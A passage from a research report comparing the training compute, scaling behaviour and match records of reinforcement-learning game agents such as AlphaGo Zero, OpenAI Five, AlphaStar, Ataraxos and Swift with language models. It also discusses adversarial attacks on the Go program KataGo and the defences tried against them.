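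DeepMind's Stratego agent, DeepNash, did not reach the level of the best human players. One of its developers recalled that it trained on 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months. Sokota and colleagues later trained an agent called Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, winning 15 games, drawing 4 and losing 1. They used 16 H100s, a newer Nvidia data-centre GPU, for a week, and another four for four days to train a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces.

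At 2025 rental prices, training costs less than $8,000 for Ataraxos and $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues estimate that Ataraxos's main training run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's compute. The difference in the number of operations is smaller, because Ataraxos's H100s do more arithmetic per dollar than DeepNash's third-generation TPUs. If a "TPU node" was a single chip, as the price estimate suggests, and both systems ran at 30% utilisation, DeepNash used 2 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP and Ataraxos's main run used 2.9 × 10^21, or 70 to 100 times less. The newer chips account for the remaining factor of five to seven in cost.

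The rental cost covers more of the computation than any other figure here. Sokota and colleagues wrote a Stratego simulator that runs on the GPU, so the GPU time includes simulating the game as well as choosing moves and learning from them.

Much of the saving came from better use of data, since Ataraxos learned from about a hundredth as many examples as DeepNash. To stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies, as it can in StarCraft II, Ataraxos takes large learning steps early in training while a strong penalty keeps its play varied, then reduces both together. It also skips positions where the chosen move made little difference to the expected result. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and produced a stronger agent.

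Some of these ideas also worked in a real-time game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only the squares near their own territory. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings and beat the two highest-rated humans. It trained only against its current self, without human games, and was rewarded only for winning or losing. AlphaStar, by contrast, learned from human replays and trained against a league of opponents, and OpenAI Five used a hand-designed reward. But Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II or Dota 2, so this result doesn't show that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could have done without such help.

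The rough totals in the next table are original calculations from the published hardware and settings, assuming 10% to 30% utilisation for the last two agents. The total for the Generals.io agent assumes H200 GPUs, which Straka and colleagues used in their other experiments.

| Agent | Reported hardware time | Learner and experience compute (FLOP) | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | about 41 TPU-years | 2–4 × 10^22 | yes |
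| ELF OpenGo | 74 V100-years | about 9 × 10^22 | yes |
| KataGo, 2019 run | 1.4 V100-years | about 2 × 10^21 | yes |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | 16 H100s for 7 days, 4 for 4 days | 1–3 × 10^21 | yes |
| Generals.io agent | 4 GPUs for 7 days | 2–7 × 10^20 | no |

### Intrinsic performance

Replications compare a few finished agents that usually differ in many ways, whereas a scaling experiment can vary network size and training length while keeping everything else fixed. In many games, however, the score is a poor measure of progress. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20. A plot of score against compute therefore has bumps caused by the scoring system.

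*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) measures an agent by its "intrinsic performance" instead of its score. This is the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size, from the same family, to the same average score. If reaching a score of 15 takes at least 10^16 FLOP, every agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10^16 FLOP, even if its own training used ten times as much.

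They tested this on three simple video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a task of labelling handwritten digits. In all of them, intrinsic performance, I, roughly followed

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

Here N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the game. N_c, E_c and the exponents α_N and α_E are fitted, and the exponents determine β. If the network is too small, the first term on the right dominates and more play hardly helps. The second term dominates when the agent has played too little, in which case a larger network hardly helps.

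Since training compute is proportional to N × E, the formula gives the best way to divide a compute budget between network size and steps played. The ideal network size grows as compute raised to the power 1/(1 + α_N/α_E). For Dota 2 this exponent was about 0.76, so with ten times as much compute, the ideal network is about 5.8 times larger and plays about 1.7 times as many steps.

The exponents depended mainly on the kind of task. The exponent for ideal network size was 0.40 to 0.65 in the video games and 0.66 to 0.80 in digit labelling. Switching a video game between easy and hard mode had no clear effect. Hilton and colleagues also varied how far into the future the digit-labelling agent counted its rewards. Looking further ahead makes it harder to tell which action earned a reward, and the number of examples needed rose roughly linearly with how far ahead the agent looked. This mostly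 multiplied the compute required rather than changing the exponent.

A Dota 2 network needs around 2,000 times as much training as a digit-labelling network of the same size to use compute efficiently. That difference is much more certain than the exponents. For language models, an early measurement gave an exponent of about 0.73, and a more careful one gave about 0.50. Hilton and colleagues think better tuning might bring the exponent close to 0.5 for every task.

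These results leave out simulator compute. When Hilton and colleagues add it to the formula, they find that it is usually inefficient to train a network that takes much less compute to run than the game does. The game has to run for every step anyway, so a somewhat larger network adds little to the total compute and learns more from each step.

### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

Board games have a natural measure of skill in the Elo rating. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He chose Hex because its difficulty can be changed by adding a row and a column. On boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, the best rating for a given amount of training compute, C, followed

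Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Perfect play is rated zero, and the formula holds from beginner level up to perfect play. Ten times as much compute adds about 500 points. Adding one row and column to the board lowers the rating by 430 points, and making up for that takes about seven times as much compute. By this formula, perfect play on a 9 × 9 board requires about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and Jones's fastest agent reached that level in under three hours on one gaming graphics card.

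Curves fitted to results on small boards predicted the results on larger ones well, and Jones saw no sudden jumps in skill as compute rose. A developer can therefore use small runs to estimate how much compute a large one will need. Jones cautions that the smoothness may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five tokens on a board with rotating quarters. They express skill as playing strength, γ, where a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Elo is 400 × log₁₀(γ). For agents with the best network size for their budget, they found

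γ ∝ C^0.55

in both games, or about 220 Elo points for ten times the compute. The slope in Hex is more than twice as steep. An agent with double its opponent's compute should win about 71% of games in Hex and 59% in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros do not know why. The games differ, and so do the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width while they varied only width.

Neumann and Gros count only the compute used for self-play, because their agents ran about 2,000 forward passes for every backward pass. This choice affects their comparison with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. They found that the ideal network size grew roughly as C^0.62, where C is compute, and by that curve both systems' networks appeared to be up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used. They took AlphaGo Zero's compute from older estimates that include self-play. Epoch AI's present figure would make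 AlphaGo Zero's ideal network about 30 times smaller and remove most of the gap. The older figure is still the right one for this comparison, because their formula measures self-play compute, though they acknowledge that the curve may not apply to Go.

### Trading training for search

An agent that searches uses compute on every move, and Jones measured how far this can replace training compute. He trained his agents with searches of 64 positions per move, then tested them on the 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which refits these results, notes that the search used in training stayed the same, so differences in skill between tests of one agent come entirely from search at run time. An agent with ten times as much training compute needed about one-fifteenth as much run-time compute to keep the same rating.

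Jones was at first surprised that training compute and run-time compute were so interchangeable, because searching at run time seemed to need much less compute. He thinks this is because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position the agent might meet.

Five seconds of search per move raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. By the Elo formula, the version without search should win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it.

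In five seconds, AlphaGo Zero's four TPUs could perform about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP at the speed estimated for its self-play. That is enough to run the 40-block network about 10,000 times, compared with once when it plays without search. At Jones's exchange rate, the extra training needed to replace a 10,000-fold search is

10^(log 10,000 / log 15) = 10^3.4 ≈ 2,500 times

In the Hex formula, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 510 points, so closing a gap of 2,130 points would take 10^4.2, or about 15,000, times as much compute. The slope for Connect Four would give a factor of nearly 10^10. None of these estimates is a serious forecast for Go, since the experiments used far smaller games and searches. But even the lowest suggests that a network without search would need thousands of times more training to play as well as one with search.

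Search also takes little compute compared with training if an agent plays rarely. If AlphaGo Zero makes 100 moves in a game, its searches take 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP, so it would have to play nearly 10 million games before its searches used as much compute as its training. Multiplying that training compute by 2,500 would be worthwhile only for an agent that played more than 20 billion games.

This is why a cap on training compute alone doesn't fully limit how strong such an agent can be. The two versions of AlphaGo Zero came from the same training run, so a cap would apply equally to both. A developer limited by the cap could also make up for less training with longer searches. At the rate Jones found, an agent with a tenth of the training compute would need about fifteen times as much search. Whoever runs the agent can add that search after training, and the cap would not cover it.

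How much a cap misses varies greatly between agents. Ataraxos gains only about 120 rating points from searching for 1.26 seconds per move on an H100, which takes about 300 times as much GPU time as using the network's move directly. Sokota and colleagues say the search can add only a limited amount because it imitates a single training update, and that Elo can understate differences in Stratego, where good players randomise. The Generals.io agent doesn't search, and it ran on a laptop processor when it reached the top of the rankings, so nearly all the compute behind its play went into training.

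Search also changes which network size is best. Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents the same run-time budget, so agents with larger networks could search fewer positions. Larger networks played better only up to a certain size. A developer whose agent will play under a time limit therefore has a reason to train a smaller network than they would choose from the training results alone.

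### A fixed game and a fixed reward

Nearly all these comparisons keep the game and the reward the same, which makes it possible to compare agents of equal skill but limits the results to that task. If one extra row on a Hex board takes seven times as much compute, a reduction in compute for Go is weak evidence of what is possible in StarCraft II, and weaker evidence still for a task without a simulator.

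Intrinsic performance has the same limitation, because it ranks agents only within one game and one family of models. Two agents rated at 10^18 FLOP, one in StarPilot and one in Dota 2, would not necessarily be equally capable. The measure also can't show how little compute another method might need. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimate that a person would need 100 to 1,000 times less play than even an infinitely wide version of their Dota 2 network to reach the same level, though people start with a lot of relevant knowledge.

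Developers of a replication also have an advantage over those making a first attempt, because they already know that the general approach works. Hernandez and Brown suggest that simply scaling up DQN, the early Atari player, to AlphaGo's level at Go could have taken a thousand or more times as much compute as AlphaGo used. No replication measures this kind of reduction in compute, because nobody trained the less efficient alternative.

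In one experiment, Straka and colleagues gave some of their Generals.io agents extra reward for progress that people consider useful, and rewarded others only for the result. The first group led by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by about 90 after 48 hours, so the designers' knowledge of the game saved compute, at least early on. Designers might not have that option for a task that people understand less well. If an agent for such a task also succeeds too rarely to learn from success alone, none of these curves applies to it.

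Sokota and colleagues come closest to testing whether agents can also learn other games with little compute. They used the same general techniques for Stratego, a shorter version called Barrage, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, and obtained the best results so far in each. For two-player Hanabi, they needed about a hundred times less compute than the previous best. But they trained separate agents for each game, with settings chosen for that game, and every game had a fast and exact simulator. The experiments don't show how much compute a single agent would need to play all four.

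## Matches and attacks: how well the agents pursue their goals

The claim that developers reached strong agency with modest compute also depends on what "strong" means. All six agents did well against expert players or the best earlier programs, though some margins were narrow. Most of those opponents played in the usual way. When researchers trained opponents to find flaws in a Go program much like AlphaGo Zero, the program lost most of its games to them, even though human amateurs can beat these opponents.

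### Results against people and earlier programs

OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. Two games are weak evidence, since a team with an even chance in each would win both a quarter of the time. The rest of the record, listed by Berner and colleagues, is more convincing. OpenAI Five lost four of its five listed games against leading teams in August 2018, then won all twelve listed games from October 2018 to the match with OG, against four different teams. The early versions concentrated on large group fights and had no way to recover after falling behind. Later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were losing.

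After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days to see whether unusual tactics would beat it consistently. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Without those, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%, so counting them makes little difference. Twenty-nine teams won the 42 games that the agent lost. At least 13 of these were repeat wins, so some teams may have found a tactic that worked more than once.

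OpenAI Five had some advantages in these games. It reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for people in laboratory tests. It also received everything its team could see at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map and menus to find it.

AlphaStar played on Battle.net, StarCraft II's public matchmaking service. DeepMind (2019) reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the final agents played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 60 to 220 had higher ratings, depending on which race AlphaStar played. AlphaStar's best rating was 6,275, and the same method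 gave 6,334 for Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project. AlphaStar was therefore about as good as some professionals, but these games don't show that it could beat the best.

Vinyals and colleagues allowed AlphaStar at most 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a movable camera, as people do. It averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than human players, but its peak rates were much lower than theirs. Speed doesn't seem to explain its results, because in a smaller training experiment, halving the action limit hardly changed the agent's strength, and removing it made the agent weaker.

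AlphaStar's opponents had agreed to take part, but it used anonymous accounts, so they did not know when they were facing it. The games took place on four of the seven maps then in use. Vinyals and colleagues note that games played under these conditions do not directly measure how easily a repeat opponent could exploit the agent. In December 2018, an earlier version with looser limits and no camera had won all ten games against two professionals. A prototype with a camera then lost a follow-up game to one of them.

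AlphaGo Zero played its published matches against other programs. Silver and colleagues reported that the version trained for three days won 100 games to 0 against the AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. In board games, MuZero was tested against AlphaZero, matching it at chess and shogi and slightly surpassing it at Go.

Sophy raced people twice in 2021. In July, three of the world's top drivers each tried to beat its lap time on one track, with a "ghost" of its car to follow. All three failed, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. On the same day, four Sophy cars lost a team event to four leading Japanese drivers by 86 points to 70. Wurman and colleagues then enlarged the network, changed some of the rewards and improved the mix of training opponents. Sophy won the October rematch 104–52, taking first and second place in all three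 races. Racing a team in traffic was therefore harder for Sophy than driving alone.

Swift has the narrowest record, with 15 wins in 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. An evenly matched racer would win at least 15 of 25 about one time in five, so the races alone don't show that Swift was better. Its best time over three laps, 17.47 seconds, was half a second faster than the best human time. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Swift responded to its sensors in 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. The human pilots had only a week to practise on the course, but their cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

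### Rewards several minutes away

Winning at Dota 2 depends on decisions whose effects appear much later. OpenAI Five's training, like Sophy's, used a discount factor, γ. Berner and colleagues convert it into a horizon, H, which describes how far ahead rewards effectively count:

H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. A γ of about 0.9993 gives a horizon of roughly three minutes.

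The researchers took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with several horizons, including three minutes as a control. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the starting agent. The gains continued up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though each extension added less. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 decisions, so the training method could use consequences that came thousands of steps after a decision.

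The longest horizons were not essential, however. OpenAI lengthened the main run's horizon to 14 minutes, but Rerun overtook that agent with a horizon of six minutes. The experiment also doesn't show whether the agent plans to destroy a tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds, a question Berner and colleagues raise.

The researchers trained small extra networks to read the agent's memory and predict whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. Training these networks did not change the agent, so it had not learned to store the information for them to read. In the first game against OG, the predictions differed between heroes in sensible ways. Two heroes' predicted chances of helping to destroy a tower rose when they attacked it, then fell to zero when human players chased them away.

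This is good evidence that the agent's memory contained information about what its heroes would do next, but weaker evidence that the agent had a plan, because a spectator could have made similar forecasts. A stronger test would be to change that part of the memory and see whether the heroes went somewhere else.

Swift also shows a hint of long-range optimisation. In one sharp manoeuvre, the human pilots were faster than Swift at the beginning and the end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesise that Swift learned to optimise over a longer stretch of track and that people plan only about one gate ahead.

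### How a weak player beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attack on KataGo. The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the attacker, in games against it. The attacker had to follow the normal rules. It could run KataGo's network on any position, so its search could predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's parameters. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.

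The first attacker exploited a scoring rule by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. The attacker took 0.13% as much compute to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written restriction on passing stopped the attack completely.

The researchers then attacked KataGo with that restriction in place, and the new attacker found a flaw in its play. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Longer search helped KataGo, but the attacker still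 won 72% of 50 games at 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its method by studying the games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, which would let a human professional beat practically any opponent.

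Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days on V100s, or 14% of the compute used for the KataGo network it defeated. That percentage makes the attack's compute use look smaller than it was, because the developers kept training KataGo long after it became superhuman. Finding the flaw took more than four times as much compute as KataGo's original run in 2019. Once the flaw was found, a person could exploit it without using any compute.

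AlphaGo Zero was not a target in these experiments. The closest evidence comes from Timbers and colleagues, who trained an attacker that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move. People have also used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other strong programs, so the weakness is probably common among programs that learn this way.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online commentary on the attack, argues that Go programs are probably not superhuman, because strong human players can beat the best of them. This is true of the KataGo of 2022 if a superhuman program is one that no person can beat reliably. But AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in 2016 is still good evidence of how strong Go programs are in ordinary play, and a professional who doesn't know the attack should expect to lose to KataGo.

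### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. The researchers then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations with a slightly different version of the attack.

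Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. They report that training the original attacker further raised its win rate against KataGo's defence from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence had. They also found a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing. Training an attacker to exploit this flaw took 6% as much compute as training its victim.

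For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo network lost only a few percent of its games against earlier attackers. The last attacker, trained with 26% of that network's compute, still beat it often. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate networks also succeeded with less than 5% of that network's compute, if KataGo didn't search for long.

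Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches and might therefore misjudge large rings. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached top human level with enough search, but it was still vulnerable to the same kind of trap.

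| Program under attack | Defence | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same practice | 512 | 91% (two-stone flaw) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | practice that includes newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
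| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated attack and defence | 512 | 81% (new attacker) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated attack and defence | 4,096 | 4% (new attacker) |
| Vision transformer | different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games against a short search won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. But none of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested by mid-2024 prevented all attacks. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender, so finding new attacks took far more compute than fixing known ones.

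Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent that meets only copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that neither side would choose. AlphaStar's league addressed this by training some agents, called exploiters, to look for weaknesses in others. In a smaller version of the league, Vinyals and colleagues found that adding exploiters made the agents stronger and harder to exploit. Most of the agents in the league were exploiters, so this protection took a lot of compute. Nobody has published an attack on AlphaStar like the one on KataGo, so it is unclear how well the protection worked.

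OpenAI Five's public games don't settle whether it had a flaw like KataGo's ring flaw, because the 3,193 teams that played it over four days could easily have missed one. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, yet as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the ring flaw before they trained a program to look for one.

### Failures outside the training conditions

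Some weaknesses appear without an attacker. Swift's gate detector learned what the course looks like under particular conditions, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the lighting changes. Human pilots cope with such changes. They can also keep racing after a crash at full speed if the drone still flies, which Swift was not trained to do.

Of Swift's ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower. None was due to lighting. Swift's control policy receives no information about the other drone, and it aims for the fastest expected time, which is only part of winning a race. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift does not adjust to whether it is ahead or behind.

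Sophy can see its opponents, but it makes strategic mistakes. It overtakes at the first opportunity on a straight, even when that leaves the other car enough room to pass it again. It also fights to overtake a driver who is about to serve a penalty, instead of waiting for that car to slow down.

### What people supplied

Each agent relied on knowledge and equipment that its developers supplied, most of which a compute figure doesn't include.

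All six agents could practise where failure did almost no harm. AlphaGo Zero used the exact rules of Go both to play and to look ahead. MuZero learned its own model for looking ahead but still needed the real game for practice. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Sophy trained in the same software in which they later played against people. Only Swift had to move from a simulation to the physical world, and its developers first had to measure how the two differed.

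The rewards also contained human knowledge, although AlphaGo Zero's depended only on whether it won or lost. Sophy's reward had eight hand-tuned parts. Without a reward for overtaking, the agent could learn to follow a fast opponent and collect the reward for progress rather than risk a crash. The developers therefore had to build Sophy's "goal" of winning out of smaller rewards.

OpenAI Five had about 20 rewards. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying a barracks 6 and losing a hero −1. Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play, so the larger rewards late in a game did not dominate learning. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for winning and losing. It needed much more training but still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently.

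Scripts also made some of OpenAI Five's decisions. They chose which abilities to improve, which items to buy and which items to keep ready for use, and they controlled the courier that delivers items. A separate program selected the heroes by searching through possible line-ups, using the agent's estimate of its chance of winning with each.

The matches used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. These limits may have favoured the agent, which had trained only under them, over professionals used to the full game. In the first game against OG, the agent's own estimate of its chance of winning rose from 53% to 65% after the human team chose its first hero, which suggests that the choice of heroes mattered.

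AlphaStar depended most on human play. The imitation phase alone produced an agent that outranked 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following human strategies in some games and penalised it for straying too far from human choices. Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of human data in a simplified version of the training. The agent reached a rating of 1,540 with all the human data but only 149 without any, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. More training might have narrowed the gap.

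### Goal pursuit or trained reflex

One can reasonably see real goal pursuit in these results, because the agents reached their goals against opponents who were trying to stop them, and did so by different routes in different situations. In the July 2021 team event, two Sophy cars passed two human drivers on a single corner. The humans had moved to protect the inside, and the cars went around them on two different lines, neither of which Sophy took when alone, so they could not have been repeating a fixed sequence of actions. OpenAI Five switched between fighting and gathering resources depending on whether it was ahead, and it beat thousands of teams it had never met.

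The opposite view is that these agents are collections of trained responses that work only in situations like those in their training. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, Sophy and Swift choose each action without searching through its consequences. If the training reward leaves something out, the agent ignores it, as Swift ignores its opponent. The Go attacks are the best evidence for this view. A beginner who learns why the ring of stones is in danger can defend it in any shape, whereas KataGo still lost to slightly different versions of the attack after training on thousands of examples.

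Whether a program uses search isn't enough to decide between these views. KataGo's explicit lookahead is the clearest form of planning in any of these programs, but KataGo also has the best-documented failure, partly because it is open source and easy to study. Its search relies on a network that misjudges the positions the search reaches.

Both views fit the evidence if they describe different situations. The agents pursue a goal flexibly and effectively in the range of situations covered by training, but outside that range they can fail in ways that a novice would avoid. It is therefore fair to call them strong against experts who play normally, but not against anyone determined to find a weakness.

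The grades below use Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale from 0 to 5. They are this report's own judgements, starting from the grades Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo. Each row describes a single trained agent, so MuZero's grades exclude the other games its method can learn. The last two columns add effectiveness.

| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Against expert play | Against a search for flaws |
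|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | far above human level | probably poor, judging by KataGo |
| MuZero, Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | far above human level | unknown, probably similar |
| AlphaStar | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | professional level | unknown |
| OpenAI Five | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | champion level, 17 heroes | 42 losses in 7,257 public games |
| Sophy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | champion level | unknown |
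| Swift | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | about champion level | unknown |

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar get the highest grade for goal complexity because they have to build resources, defend and attack at the same time, and trade these off over thousands of decisions. Swift gets the lowest because its policy has little to balance beyond flying fast and keeping the next gate in view. Swift scores highest on efficacy only because it moves a real object.

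The equal grades for autonomy are the most debatable, because the scale does not measure how much each agent relies on what its designers supplied.

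## The agents' training compute beside that of language models

Comparing the agents with language models requires counting the same kinds of compute for both. The table below includes both learner compute and experience compute, because training such an agent requires playing the games as well as learning from them. This choice hardly affects the figures for language models up to GPT-4.

The language-model figures come from Epoch AI, except the one for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives nearly 10^27 operations for that model. That is more than fifty million times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018.

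| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times as much Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 24 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | October 2017 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1,600 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1,600 |
| AlphaStar, whole league | October 2019 | 1.4–2.2 × 10^23 | 2,300–3,600 |
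| OpenAI Five, at the match with OG | April 2019 | 8.9 × 10^22 | 5,600 |
| T5-11B, a Google text model | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 15,000 |
| MuZero, Go | November 2019 | 2–3 × 10^22 | 17,000–25,000 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 260,000 |
| Sophy, one racing policy | October 2021 | 3–5 × 10^18 | 100–180 million |
| Swift, main policy run | August 2023 | at most 5.3 × 10^16 | at least 9 billion |

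If only learner compute is counted, Grok 4 used about 4,500 times as much as AlphaStar, 7,500 times as much as OpenAI Five and 770,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. For Swift, the ratio is about 10^10 on either count. It would be higher if the drone's tiny networks did as little arithmetic as their size suggests.

The figures for the newest language models are the least certain. A separate Epoch AI list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives different figures from the table for several of them. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 instead of 2.1 × 10^26, and Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 instead of 3.5 × 10^26. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer. But even if the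 figure for Grok 4 were 30 times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about 50 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

The total for GPT-6 Astra fits what OpenAI has said about its hardware. According to *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a report on the Chinese games site 3DM, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. At about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilisation, 100,000 chips would take five months to perform 10^27 FLOP, or about half that with 8-bit arithmetic.

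GPT-6 Astra may not be the largest training run of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put growth in training compute at fivefold a year. At that rate, training compute would reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP fourteen months after Grok 4. Either a developer has trained a larger model without disclosing its compute, growth has slowed, or one of the two estimates is off by a factor of three.

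All six agents are small by today's standard. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At that rate, it could perform the operations used to train AlphaGo Zero in about half an hour and those used to train OpenAI Five in eight minutes. Nobody could train either agent that fast, because each round of self-play needs the network from the round before. No one has disclosed a game-playing agent trained with as much compute as is now usual for language models. Epoch AI included game-playing systems in its search for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but none of the 33 models it identified was a game-playing system.

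### Rank in their own time

The result is different if each agent is set beside the largest language system that Epoch AI lists up to the same date.

| Agent | Date | Largest language system by then (FLOP) | Agent's compute relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | GNMT, 6.6 × 10^21 | 48 times |
| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | GNMT, 6.6 × 10^21 | 13 times |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | T5-11B, 3.3 × 10^22 | 4 to 7 times |
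| MuZero, Go | November 2019 | T5-11B, 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.6 to 0.9 times |
| Sophy | October 2021 | FLAN 137B, 2.0 × 10^24 | about 1/500,000 |
| Swift | August 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | at most 1/400,000,000 |

GNMT was Google's 2016 translation system, and FLAN 137B was a Google language model that followed written instructions. Three of the six agents used several times as much compute as any language system of their time, and MuZero's Go run came close to the compute of the largest language system of its time.

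OpenAI used about 47 times as much compute to train OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 agent, as it used to train GPT-2, which it announced two months before the agent beat OG in 2019. Bhatia gives a higher figure for GPT-2, about 5 × 10^21 operations, which would lower the ratio to 18.

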